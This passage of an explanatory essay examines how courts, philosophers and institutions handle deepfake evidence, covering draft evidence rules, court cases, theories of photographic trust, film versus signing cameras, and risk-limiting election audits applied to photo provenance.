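| Delfino | Persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine |
| LaMonaca | Provide corroborating evidence |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | After a credible challenge, persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine |

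### A federal rule held in reserve

The last rule in the table comes from the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, said in May that Rule 901 did not need to be amended for now because few courts had faced the problem. The committee prepared a draft anyway so it could act quickly if that changed.

Under the draft, a party who calls an item a deepfake must offer enough evidence to support a finding that someone fabricated it with generative AI before the court will inquire further. The other side must then convince the judge that the item is probably authentic. The draft's explanatory note says that testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough, because the committee reasons that such a witness may sincerely mistake a fake for the real thing.

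The draft also covers documents that normally need no witness to authenticate them. A properly notarised deed would lose that exemption if the opponent produced credible evidence that someone had made it with AI. The party relying on the deed might then have to call the notary as a witness or produce the notary's journal.

The committee based its decision to wait partly on a survey of federal judges in January 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 931 judges (45% of those surveyed) replied, and that only 15 had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. According to Starling Lab, only five of those 15 thought the committee should consider changing the rules.

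The survey can't count fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings of something that never happened, and someone was indicted, though prosecutors later dropped the case. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and the committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey. Federal courts also don't handle most family disputes, where a Virginia judge said fabricated images had become common.

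When the committee met again in Boston in October, Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, had suggested eight kinds of evidence that might justify an inquiry. Brinsa points out that at most two of them concern what someone can see or hear in the recording. The others include missing original files, gaps in the chain of custody, the other side's known use of AI tools, and independent evidence that contradicts the recording.

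If courts used that list, a photographer who had kept the camera file or an uncut roll of film would be harder to challenge. Someone who had only a copy forwarded by a friend would be in a weaker position, even if the picture was genuine.

A separate draft, Rule 707, would require parties who offer openly acknowledged AI output without an expert to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. It would presumably cover a detection program's verdict that a photograph is fake. The committee revised the draft after public comments but held it back in May for further study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

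A 2025 Louisiana law requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it in court. Lawyers are best placed to ask a client for the original file, but even a diligent lawyer may miss a good fake.

### Court decisions on generated evidence

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, one side submitted a video of a supposed witness. Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm* says that Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitching. She dismissed the case, which appears to be the first in which a judge caught a deepfake video submitted as authentic evidence. The case shows that existing procedures can deal with a crude fake, but better generators no longer leave such obvious clues.

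In other cases, the use of AI is disclosed. In Arizona, Gabriel Horcasitas was convicted of manslaughter for shooting a man in a road-rage confrontation. At sentencing, the victim's sister played a video in which an AI-generated version of her brother addressed the court. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the figure said it had been recreated with AI but called the video a true representation of who the victim was. An appeals court left the conviction in place but threw out the sentence of ten and a half years, ruling that the judge had relied on an unreliable video.

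The judge could learn from the label how the family had made the video, but not whether the dead man would have said those words. If his sister had read a statement aloud instead, it would have been clearer whose opinion the judge was hearing.

Software can also add false detail to a genuine recording. In a Washington murder case, *State v. Puloka*, the defence offered a phone video that it had enhanced with AI. As the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains, the court excluded the enhanced version, partly because it showed what the software calculated should be there rather than what had happened.

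Two recent decisions show how differently courts can treat a certificate and a witness. Both appear in a memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026):

- *United States v. Gogic*: prosecutors offered messages that European police had captured from an encrypted phone service, with a certificate but no witness who could explain the capture or decryption. The court refused to admit them without more evidence, because the certificate showed only that someone had copied the files from a storage device.
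- *United States v. Gafford*: a woman whose post kept disappearing mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother as a test. It arrived. She then mailed one to her own home and traced it to the defendant's address. An appeals court accepted her evidence although she couldn't explain how the device worked.

A single successful test shows little about how often a tracker fails, and the memo says her testimony was sufficient only because the standard is so low. Even so, the defence could question her about what she had done. In *Gogic* the government had nobody to answer questions about the stage where the messages might have changed.

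Courts have generally rejected unsupported claims that evidence is fake. Furman cites *United States v. Peterson*, in which the defence wanted to show how easy it is to fake a text message. An appeals court agreed that the trial judge could exclude the demonstration because nothing connected it to Peterson's case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a court overturned a judgment for the defendant after the defence lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis.

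Canadian courts take a similar approach. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes an Ontario judge who accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that police had altered body-camera footage. These rulings limit the liar's dividend in court, where a judge can require reasons, but not on social media, where nobody can.

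The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports no confirmed cases of US lawyers knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence. Pfefferkorn thinks this is because they could lose their licences. People who represent themselves don't face that risk, and Starling Lab says some have tried to submit deepfakes.

Pfefferkorn worries more that signed pictures could make unsigned ones look suspicious. She gives the example of a $9,000 camera with Content Credentials, which poorer people can't afford. Cheaper phones can now sign pictures too, but many people still don't own one. Jurors may already be less inclined to believe a poor witness, and a lawyer could use the missing signature to reinforce that prejudice. Cheng is similarly concerned that if trust depends on the source, groups that jurors already distrust will find it harder to prove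 anything.

### Four philosophers on why recordings deserve trust

Philosophers have asked what made recordings trustworthy. In *Transparent Pictures* (1984), Kendall Walton argued that people literally see things through photographs, as they do through a mirror or a telescope. He imagined an explorer who returns from the jungle with a picture of a dinosaur. A sketch would depend on what the explorer believed he saw, so he might have drawn the same thing after a hallucination. A photograph would depend on what was in front of the camera, whatever he believed.

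Walton added that a picture must preserve visual similarities. If a machine typed an accurate description of the jungle, the text would depend on the scene too, but nobody would see a dinosaur through it.

A picture generated from a written prompt fails Walton's test because changing the scene would not change the picture. His theory explains that a negative seems special because light from the scene physically altered it. But the theory defines a photograph without explaining how to recognise one. Goodman-Wilson's negatives do depend on what was in front of his camera, which was a television screen, so on Walton's account people looking at them see that screen.

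Don Fallis approaches the problem through probability. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), he argues that a video carries information about an event to the extent that seeing it changes the probability that the event took place. One way to measure this, in bits, is:

information = log₂ [P(event | video) / P(event)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a politician took a bribe. If he did, there is a 20% chance that a video of it will appear. If he didn't, there is a 0.2% chance that a convincing fake will appear. A video then raises the probability that he took the bribe from 50% to 99% and carries 0.99 bits of information. If cheap software raises the chance of a fake to 10%, the same video raises the probability only to 67% and carries about 0.42 bits.

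Fallis argues that people lose knowledge even if no fake ever fools them, because genuine videos now carry less information. On his account, the value of a physical anchor as evidence depends on how often a forger could produce the same object. A negative carries much information if forgers rarely make one, and far less once they can order one for $30. Walton would see an important difference between a negative of a real street and a negative of a screen, but for Fallis the difference helps viewers only if they can detect it.

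In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), Regina Rini argues that recordings support testimony in two ways. They can correct particular false statements, and the possibility that a recording exists encourages people to be truthful and careful even when nobody checks. If deepfakes make recordings less trustworthy, testimony may become less reliable too.

Cheng expects courts to rely more on witnesses as recordings lose value. If Rini is right, testimony will become less reliable at the same time, which is a serious problem for Cheng's view. Courts can reduce the damage with cross-examination and the threat of perjury charges, but people telling stories at work or online face neither.

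Rini's account also implies a limit to what film can do. A negative could correct a false statement in a particular dispute, but few people carry film cameras, so a politician has little reason to fear that someone nearby is using one. Phones made recording common enough to affect everyday behaviour. Phones that sign their recordings might preserve that effect if enough people used them, but signing would do less if owners had to switch it on.

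Joshua Habgood-Coote thinks warnings like these exaggerate what technology used to guarantee. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), he points out that people have manipulated photographs since the medium's early years. He argues that recordings became reliable through social practices, including norms for making, describing and sharing them, and penalties for breaking those norms. He also thinks predictions of a general collapse distract from the harm deepfakes already do, especially to women who appear in fake pornography without their consent.

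The history of photojournalism supports Habgood-Coote's view well. World Press Photo can disqualify a photographer who changes a picture, and its requests for film and raw files matter because contestants have to comply. The owners of the Cottingley plates had good originals but no practice that would have exposed the paper fairies. For Habgood-Coote, a negative guarantees very little unless someone has a duty to keep it and others have a right to inspect it.

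Habgood-Coote's argument is less reassuring where nobody can enforce the norms. An agency can dismiss a photographer who fakes a picture, but someone posting anonymously can publish a thousand fakes and return under another name. On Fallis's theory, enforcement matters because it makes convincing fakes less common, so each recording carries more information. The two theories conflict less than their tone suggests, but Habgood-Coote still has to show that social practices can adapt as quickly as forgery becomes easier.

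The Simpson photographs fit Rini's account because they contradicted a denial Simpson had made under oath. But once the defence had called Scull's picture a forgery, it was not enough without Flammer's rolls of film and an old football publication. These existed because photographers routinely kept their film and a publisher had printed one of the pictures for fans.

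## Physical anchors and digital signatures compared

Flammer's film helped settle the argument over Simpson's shoes because the trial gave both sides time to question it. An editor twenty minutes from publication needs a faster check, and a reader with only a phone needs one that works without the film. The table compares five anchors on the four questions about a record and on the practical limits on their use. An "in-person check" here means an official confirms someone's identity.

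| | Film negative | Paper original | Notarised statement | In-person check | Signing camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Can link a frame to a camera, but rarely to a person | Handwriting and materials give clues | Identifies who signed or swore | Identifies the person present, with some errors | Identifies a genuine camera or its maker |
| Integrity | Retouching usually leaves traces | Erasures and additions may leave traces | Weak if someone can swap the pages | Does not apply | Any change to the signed file breaks the signature |
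| Time | Neighbouring frames and camera dust may narrow the date | Materials set an earliest date | Gives the date of the notarial act | Gives the date of the meeting | Gives a time window if the camera uses a trusted clock |
| Truth | Records what faced the lens, which may be a staged scene or a screen | Leaves the contents untested | Adds a penalty for lying if the statement is sworn | Leaves the person's story untested | Same limits as film |
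| Cost per item | About 29 cents a frame, plus processing | Cents for a sheet, far more for laboratory tests | A notary's fee | Travel and staff time | Almost nothing after the camera and any licence |
| Time to verify | Hours to months | Days to months | Minutes to phone the notary, longer to test the claim | Minutes, plus travel | Usually seconds |
| Checking at a distance | Poor, because a scan loses much of the evidence | Poor, for the same reason | Partial, because the notary can confirm the act | Poor, because others must trust the official | Good for anyone with the file and software |
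| What one successful attack compromises | One picture or roll | One document, or more if it enters an archive | One statement, or all of a corrupt notary's acts | One identity and every account opened with it | Every picture that a stolen key signs |
| Detecting and reversing failure | Examiners may detect a fake, but nobody can replace a lost negative | Same as film | A journal may expose a fraud, and a court can cancel a deed | The issuer can cancel a passport or account once it learns of the fraud | The maker can revoke a key, but honest users may suffer too |
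| Risk to the person who made the record | Police can seize the roll and see the other frames | The handwriting may identify the writer | The statement names its maker | The visitor has to show their face | Low if the signature is anonymous, higher if it names the owner |

### The cost of a second forgery

Each physical forgery takes money and effort, whereas a signing key may be expensive to steal but almost free to use afterward. Suppose a convincing negative takes $250 of work and materials, and stealing a camera's key costs $50,000. A forger who needs one picture would choose film. The two methods cost the same at 200 pictures. At 10,000 pictures, film would cost $2.5 million, and the key still about $50,000.

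With these invented prices, a well-protected key discourages people who forge only a few pictures, while film discourages those who forge many. Real systems may be much cheaper to attack, because a forger can look for a flaw instead of stealing a key. Horshack, for example, got a Nikon camera to sign a generated picture using only a second camera and some file editing.

Someone who steals a signing key can sign any number of fakes, but each one gives somebody another chance to notice and report the theft, so a careful thief might use the key only a few times. The damage also depends on whose key it is. A key from one camera can produce fakes only in that camera's name, while a manufacturer's key could certify thousands of cameras that don't exist. Because all of Apple's reference images share one signature, its signing service is a more attractive target than any one phone.

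A single physical forgery can also do repeated damage. A criminal can use one morphed passport at many borders, and Drewe's false archive records supported a series of fake paintings. But neither forgery makes it easier to fake other people's passports or paintings.

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key quickly but may take much longer to restore its signing service. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* reports that Nikon had not brought back signing on the Z6III by early 2026, several months after suspending it. A forged negative does not interrupt other photographers' work in this way.

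### Who can do the checking

Millions of people can check a digitally signed picture at the same time, each with their own copy. Giving a million readers ten minutes each with a negative would take 19 years, so in practice they have to rely on an examiner's report. Examiners can disagree, as AP and World Press Photo did over largely the same evidence from Trang Bang. Two people who check a signature with the same software and list of trusted issuers should get the same result, although the check covers less than an examination does.

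That advantage depends on the signature reaching the reader. According to Fstoppers, pictures on Instagram and X in April 2026 still came with no verifiable history, even if the photographer had signed them in the camera. Certificates for Content Credentials also come from a few commercial issuers, and independent photojournalists have no free alternative. Canon at first limited its signing feature to registered news agencies.

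Physical evidence can put its owner at greater risk than a digital signature does. A photographer at a banned protest can publish one signed picture and keep the rest of the memory card hidden. If she instead has to prove the picture is authentic with an uncut roll of film, the neighbouring frames may show who let her into a building. A notarised statement adds her name and address to the evidence. An agency can protect her by showing the roll and statement only to an examiner it trusts, but then the public must trust the examiner as well.

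### How much film the world can use

Film could not replace digital photography at anything near today's scale. People took about 80 billion photographs a year in the 1990s, according to Deloitte's *Photo sharing* (2016). PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025) reports a forecast of 2.1 trillion for 2025, about 26 times as many. People took 94% of pictures in 2024 with smartphones.

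Film is popular again but accounts for a tiny share of this total. There were 42 million active film-camera users in 2025, according to *Gen Z's analog obsession is reviving a film camera market* (Rozental, 2026). If each of them shot ten rolls of 36 pictures a year, which is probably an overestimate for people who use disposable cameras at parties, they would take about 15 billion photographs, or 0.7% of the total.

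A 36-exposure roll of Kodak Gold, a common colour film, cost an average of $10.34 in the first half of 2026, according to Digital Camera World's *Trends make film photography feel expensive*. That is about 29 cents a frame before processing, so film for 2.1 trillion pictures a year would cost roughly $600 billion. Cost matters much less if photographers use film only for pictures that someone may dispute, because a newspaper could easily afford a few rolls for an important assignment.

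Only a few companies could supply more film. CameraGX's *Who's really manufacturing film in 2025?*, an enthusiast's survey, names Eastman Kodak, Fujifilm and Harman as makers of colour film, with the German firm ORWO as a possible fourth. Several others make black-and-white film, including Foma in the Czech Republic and Adox in Germany, but Harman has about 80% of that market. The brand on the box is not always the manufacturer. Kodak makes the Fujicolor 200 sold in the United States, and Harman makes one of Fujifilm's black-and-white films in England.

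By 2022, Kodak had quadrupled its film output by running its lines around the clock, according to RedShark News' *Will critical chemical shortages derail the analog film revival?*. The supply of developing chemicals may be harder to expand. Only two companies make them on a large scale, one in Belgium and one in Michigan. Three of the ingredients used to develop colour film come only from China, and four used for black-and-white film come only from India. The price of silver rose from $15.70 an ounce in 2015 to more than $72 in 2025.

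Speed is a bigger problem for news. Colour film takes between half an hour and an hour to process, including washing and drying, although it normally spends only three and a quarter minutes in the developer. Someone then has to scan the film. A photographer without a darkroom may have to wait days for a laboratory. A digital camera with a network connection can send a picture to an editor within a minute.

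Film is therefore more useful for a second record than for the picture an agency publishes first. A photographer could send digital pictures from a demonstration and shoot one roll of film there in case of a dispute. She would have to decide this before she knew what would happen, and shooting film would leave her less time for the digital camera.

### Paper ballots behind electronic counts

Elections can combine a fast electronic record with a slower physical one. Machines count the votes, and officials then read a random sample of the paper ballots by hand. They need to read all the ballots only if the sample casts doubt on the result.

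A risk-limiting audit either finds strong evidence that the reported winner won or continues to a full hand count, which corrects the result if it is wrong. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. *Auditing Indian Elections* (Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues, 2019) explains that this limit applies whatever caused the error, including an attack by someone who knows how the audit works.

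The most efficient common type is a ballot-comparison audit:

1. The voting system produces a record of how it read each ballot.
2. Officials count the ballots in each box without relying on the voting machines, and make a list called a ballot manifest.
3. Someone generates a random number in public, and software uses it to choose ballots.
4. People read the chosen ballots and compare each one with the machine's record of it.
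5. The audit stops if the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise officials draw more ballots, up to a full count if necessary.

If the sample contains no discrepancies, the number of ballots needed is approximately:

*n* ≈ 2*γ* ln(1/*α*) / *m*

Here *n* is the sample size, *α* is the risk limit, and ln is the natural logarithm. The margin, *m*, is the winner's lead in votes divided by all ballots cast, including invalid ones. With several candidates, the lead is the smallest of any winner over any loser. The constant *γ* is a safety allowance, slightly above 1, that keeps one serious error from forcing a full count.

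Suppose 100,000 people vote and the reported winner leads by 10,000 votes, a margin of 10%. If the result is wrong, the machines must have overstated the lead by at least 10,000 votes. One misread ballot can add at most two votes to the lead, by turning a vote for the loser into one for the winner. At least 5,000 ballots, or 5%, must therefore disagree with their records. The chance that 59 randomly chosen ballots include none of these is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

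The safety allowance adds a few more. Lindeman and Stark, who simplified the method in 2012, suggest a *γ* of 1.03905. With a 5% risk limit, the calculation is:

*n* ≈ 2 × 1.03905 × ln(20) / 0.10 ≈ 62

This matches their stopping rule, as Mohanty and colleagues state it, when all the discrepancy terms are zero. The formula uses an approximation that slightly overstates the sample size. The more exact version in *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of Berkeley course notes, gives 61.

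Discrepancies make the audit longer. In this example, an error that overstated the lead by one vote would add about 14 ballots to the sample, and one that overstated it by two votes would add about 68. If *γ* were exactly 1, a single two-vote error would force a full hand count, even if it occurred only because an official pulled the wrong ballot from the box.

The number of voters doesn't appear in the formula, so a 10% margin needs about 62 ballots in a town or a large country. Close contests need more. They are especially expensive for a ballot-polling audit, in which officials read random ballots without comparing them with individual machine records. Rivest (2015), in *DiffSum*, gives an estimate of 2 ln(1/*α*) / *m*² for a standard polling method. With a 5% risk limit, the two formulas give these approximate sample sizes:

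| Margin | Ballot comparison, no discrepancies | Ballot polling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31 | 150 |
| 10% | 62 | 600 |
| 5% | 125 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 620 | 60,000 |

### Audits in practice

On 4 December, Monroe County, Indiana, audited three races from the November 2026 election. Members of the public rolled a ten-sided die 20 times to produce the random starting number (Askins, 2026, *Monroe County’s election results pass audit*). Software chose the boxes, and officials cut each stack of ballots six times, like a pack of cards, before taking the top one. The audit took less than two hours, and all three races met a 1% risk limit after 61 of nearly 43,000 ballots.

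The resemblance to the worked example is a coincidence. Askins mentions no comparison with machine records of individual ballots, so this was apparently a polling audit. Under Rivest's formula, a sample of 61 ballots at a 1% risk limit would imply a lead of about 39 percentage points in the closest race. A tight contest would have taken far longer to audit. For the two races that extended beyond the county, the audit checked only the votes cast in Monroe.

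Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that Georgia hand-counted more than a million ballots to audit 20 contests in November 2026. The work an audit requires depends largely on its method. The state's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, but Stark (2023), who developed the first risk-limiting audits, calculates that a more efficient method would have needed about 1,300.

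Reading the ballots is only part of the work. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) puts one early audit at $0.35 per ballot, so a sample of 62 would cost about $22. But Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, estimate that in large states with moderate margins, making the manifest takes 95% to 99% of the total time. They propose weighing or measuring stacks of ballots, then hand-counting randomly selected batches to check the machines' totals. In their model, this would make a comparison audit in California about 438 times faster at a 3% margin.

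A particular ballot can also be hard to find. Many polling-place machines drop ballots into a bin in random order to protect voters' privacy, so an official may have to search half a box for one. Some places avoid this by hand-counting whole batches. Fuller and colleagues report that at a 1% margin in Connecticut, this would mean reading more than 500,000 ballots, compared with about 1,200 for a ballot-comparison audit. The 1,200 is about twice the figure in the table above, presumably because it allows for some discrepancies.

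### What sampling needs

The mathematics works only if the paper is trustworthy. A risk-limiting audit needs:

- Records made at the time: each voter has to mark the paper or check what the machine printed on it.
- Secure custody: nobody can add, remove or replace ballots before the audit.
- An accurate manifest: an error in the batch sizes about as large as the margin can invalidate the risk limit.
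- A fixed electronic record: officials must save the machine's results before anyone knows which ballots the audit will choose.
- Power to correct the result: officials have to continue to a full count if the evidence requires it.

Mohanty and colleagues call an audit of an unreliable paper trail "security theater". They describe a weakness in India's voting machines, which print a slip for the voter to check. A corrupted machine could add an electronic vote and print a matching slip when nobody was looking. Even a full hand count of the slips would then confirm the false total.

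An agency could apply the same method to a photographic archive by comparing a random sample of published pictures with the negatives or raw files. If a fraction *f* of the pictures are fake and each check is reliable, the chance that *n* checks find no fakes is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% are fake, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. An agency with 100,000 pictures could complete those checks in a few weeks.

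Sampling is much worse at finding a single fake. An agency with one fake among 100,000 pictures would have to check 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Because a single false photograph can ruin somebody's life, while a false ballot rarely changes an election, an agency still needs to examine an individual picture when someone gives a good reason to doubt it.

Random checks can discourage repeated cheating, however. If an agency checks 5% of submissions, a photographer who sends 50 fakes has a 92% chance of having at least one checked, but someone who sends only one fake has a 95% chance of avoiding a check. The agency has to choose pictures after photographers submit them, because a photographer who knew the selection in advance could prepare good evidence for those pictures alone. Photographers must also have kept the originals before the selection is made.

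### Four layers for one photograph

A combined scheme can give a single important picture more protection. Suppose a news photographer sees a police officer fire into a crowd at 16:20. The interior ministry later says that her picture is AI-generated. She and her agency have prepared four layers of evidence:

1. Signed capture: her camera signs the picture and the other 39 she takes on that street.
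2. Adjoining frames: the agency keeps all 40 files, which show the crowd before the shot and people running afterwards.
3. Deposited hash: at 16:45 the agency registers one hash covering all 40 files with an independent timestamping service.
4. Sworn statement: the next morning she swears before a notary that she took the pictures at that place and time. Her statement includes the same hash.

The signature and hash are ready before most editors could publish the picture, and neither requires the agency to reveal the other frames. The sworn statement can come later without delaying publication. The table shows how each layer performs against six attacks.

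| Attack | Signed capture | Adjoining frames | Deposited hash | Sworn statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a published copy | Exposes it | Help to expose it | Exposes it | Exposes it through the hash |
| A forger signs a generated picture with a stolen key | Fails | Make it harder | Helps only if the theft came after the deposit | Requires a named person to lie |
| Someone photographs a screen | Fails without a good depth test | Make it harder | Fails | Requires a named person to lie |
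| Someone gives an old picture a new date | Exposes it if the camera has a trusted clock | Often expose it | Fails | Requires a named person to lie |
| Someone gives a new picture an old date | Exposes it if the camera has a trusted clock | May expose it | Exposes a missing early deposit | Requires a named person to lie |
| People stage the scene | Fails | Make it harder | Fails | Deters a photographer who knows |

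Suppose the ministry publishes a version in which a protester holds a gun. The camera's signature won't match that version, and the agency can show that its own existed at 16:45. If someone steals the camera's key a month later and signs another version, both pictures will have valid signatures, but only the agency's will have the earlier deposit.

The deposit also keeps the photographer from improving her evidence undetected after the ministry objects. If she removed frame 18 or generated a more convincing frame 19, the hash would no longer match the deposited one. A hash of the disputed picture alone would not reveal either change.

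Several layers still depend on the same equipment. A forger with the camera's key could sign 40 generated frames as easily as one, so the adjoining frames add little security against key theft, although the forger would have to make them all consistent. A roll of film from a second camera would be more independent, because the forger would also have to make physical negatives that matched the digital pictures. The film would cost about $10 before processing. If someone staged the event, both cameras would still record it.

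All four layers also depend on the photographer's honesty. If she helped stage the shooting, she could sign the pictures, keep a convincing sequence, deposit the hash and lie to the notary. The layers depend on the agency too if it keeps the only copies of the files and chooses who may examine them. None of them helps a reader who sees a screenshot and never looks for the evidence.

These shared failures limit the likelihood ratio. Suppose genuine pictures always pass. Let *s* be the share of forgeries made by someone who can defeat every layer, *p* the chance that any other forgery gets past one layer, and *k* the number of independent layers. The ratio for a picture that passes is:

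1 / [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*ᵏ]

If four layers each independently stop 90% of ordinary forgeries, one ordinary forgery in 10,000 passes all four. If 1% of all forgeries come from a dishonest photographer who can defeat every layer, about one forgery in 99 passes. Two layers would let through about one in 50, and adding more layers with the same weakness could never reduce the rate below one in 100.

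Evidence from someone other than the photographer can exceed that limit. Suppose a resident filmed the street from a window, and such a video would agree with only one in ten forgeries of either kind. The ratio would then rise from 99 to about 990. The video doesn't need a signature from the resident's phone, as long as investigators can establish that the resident filmed it independently of the photographer.
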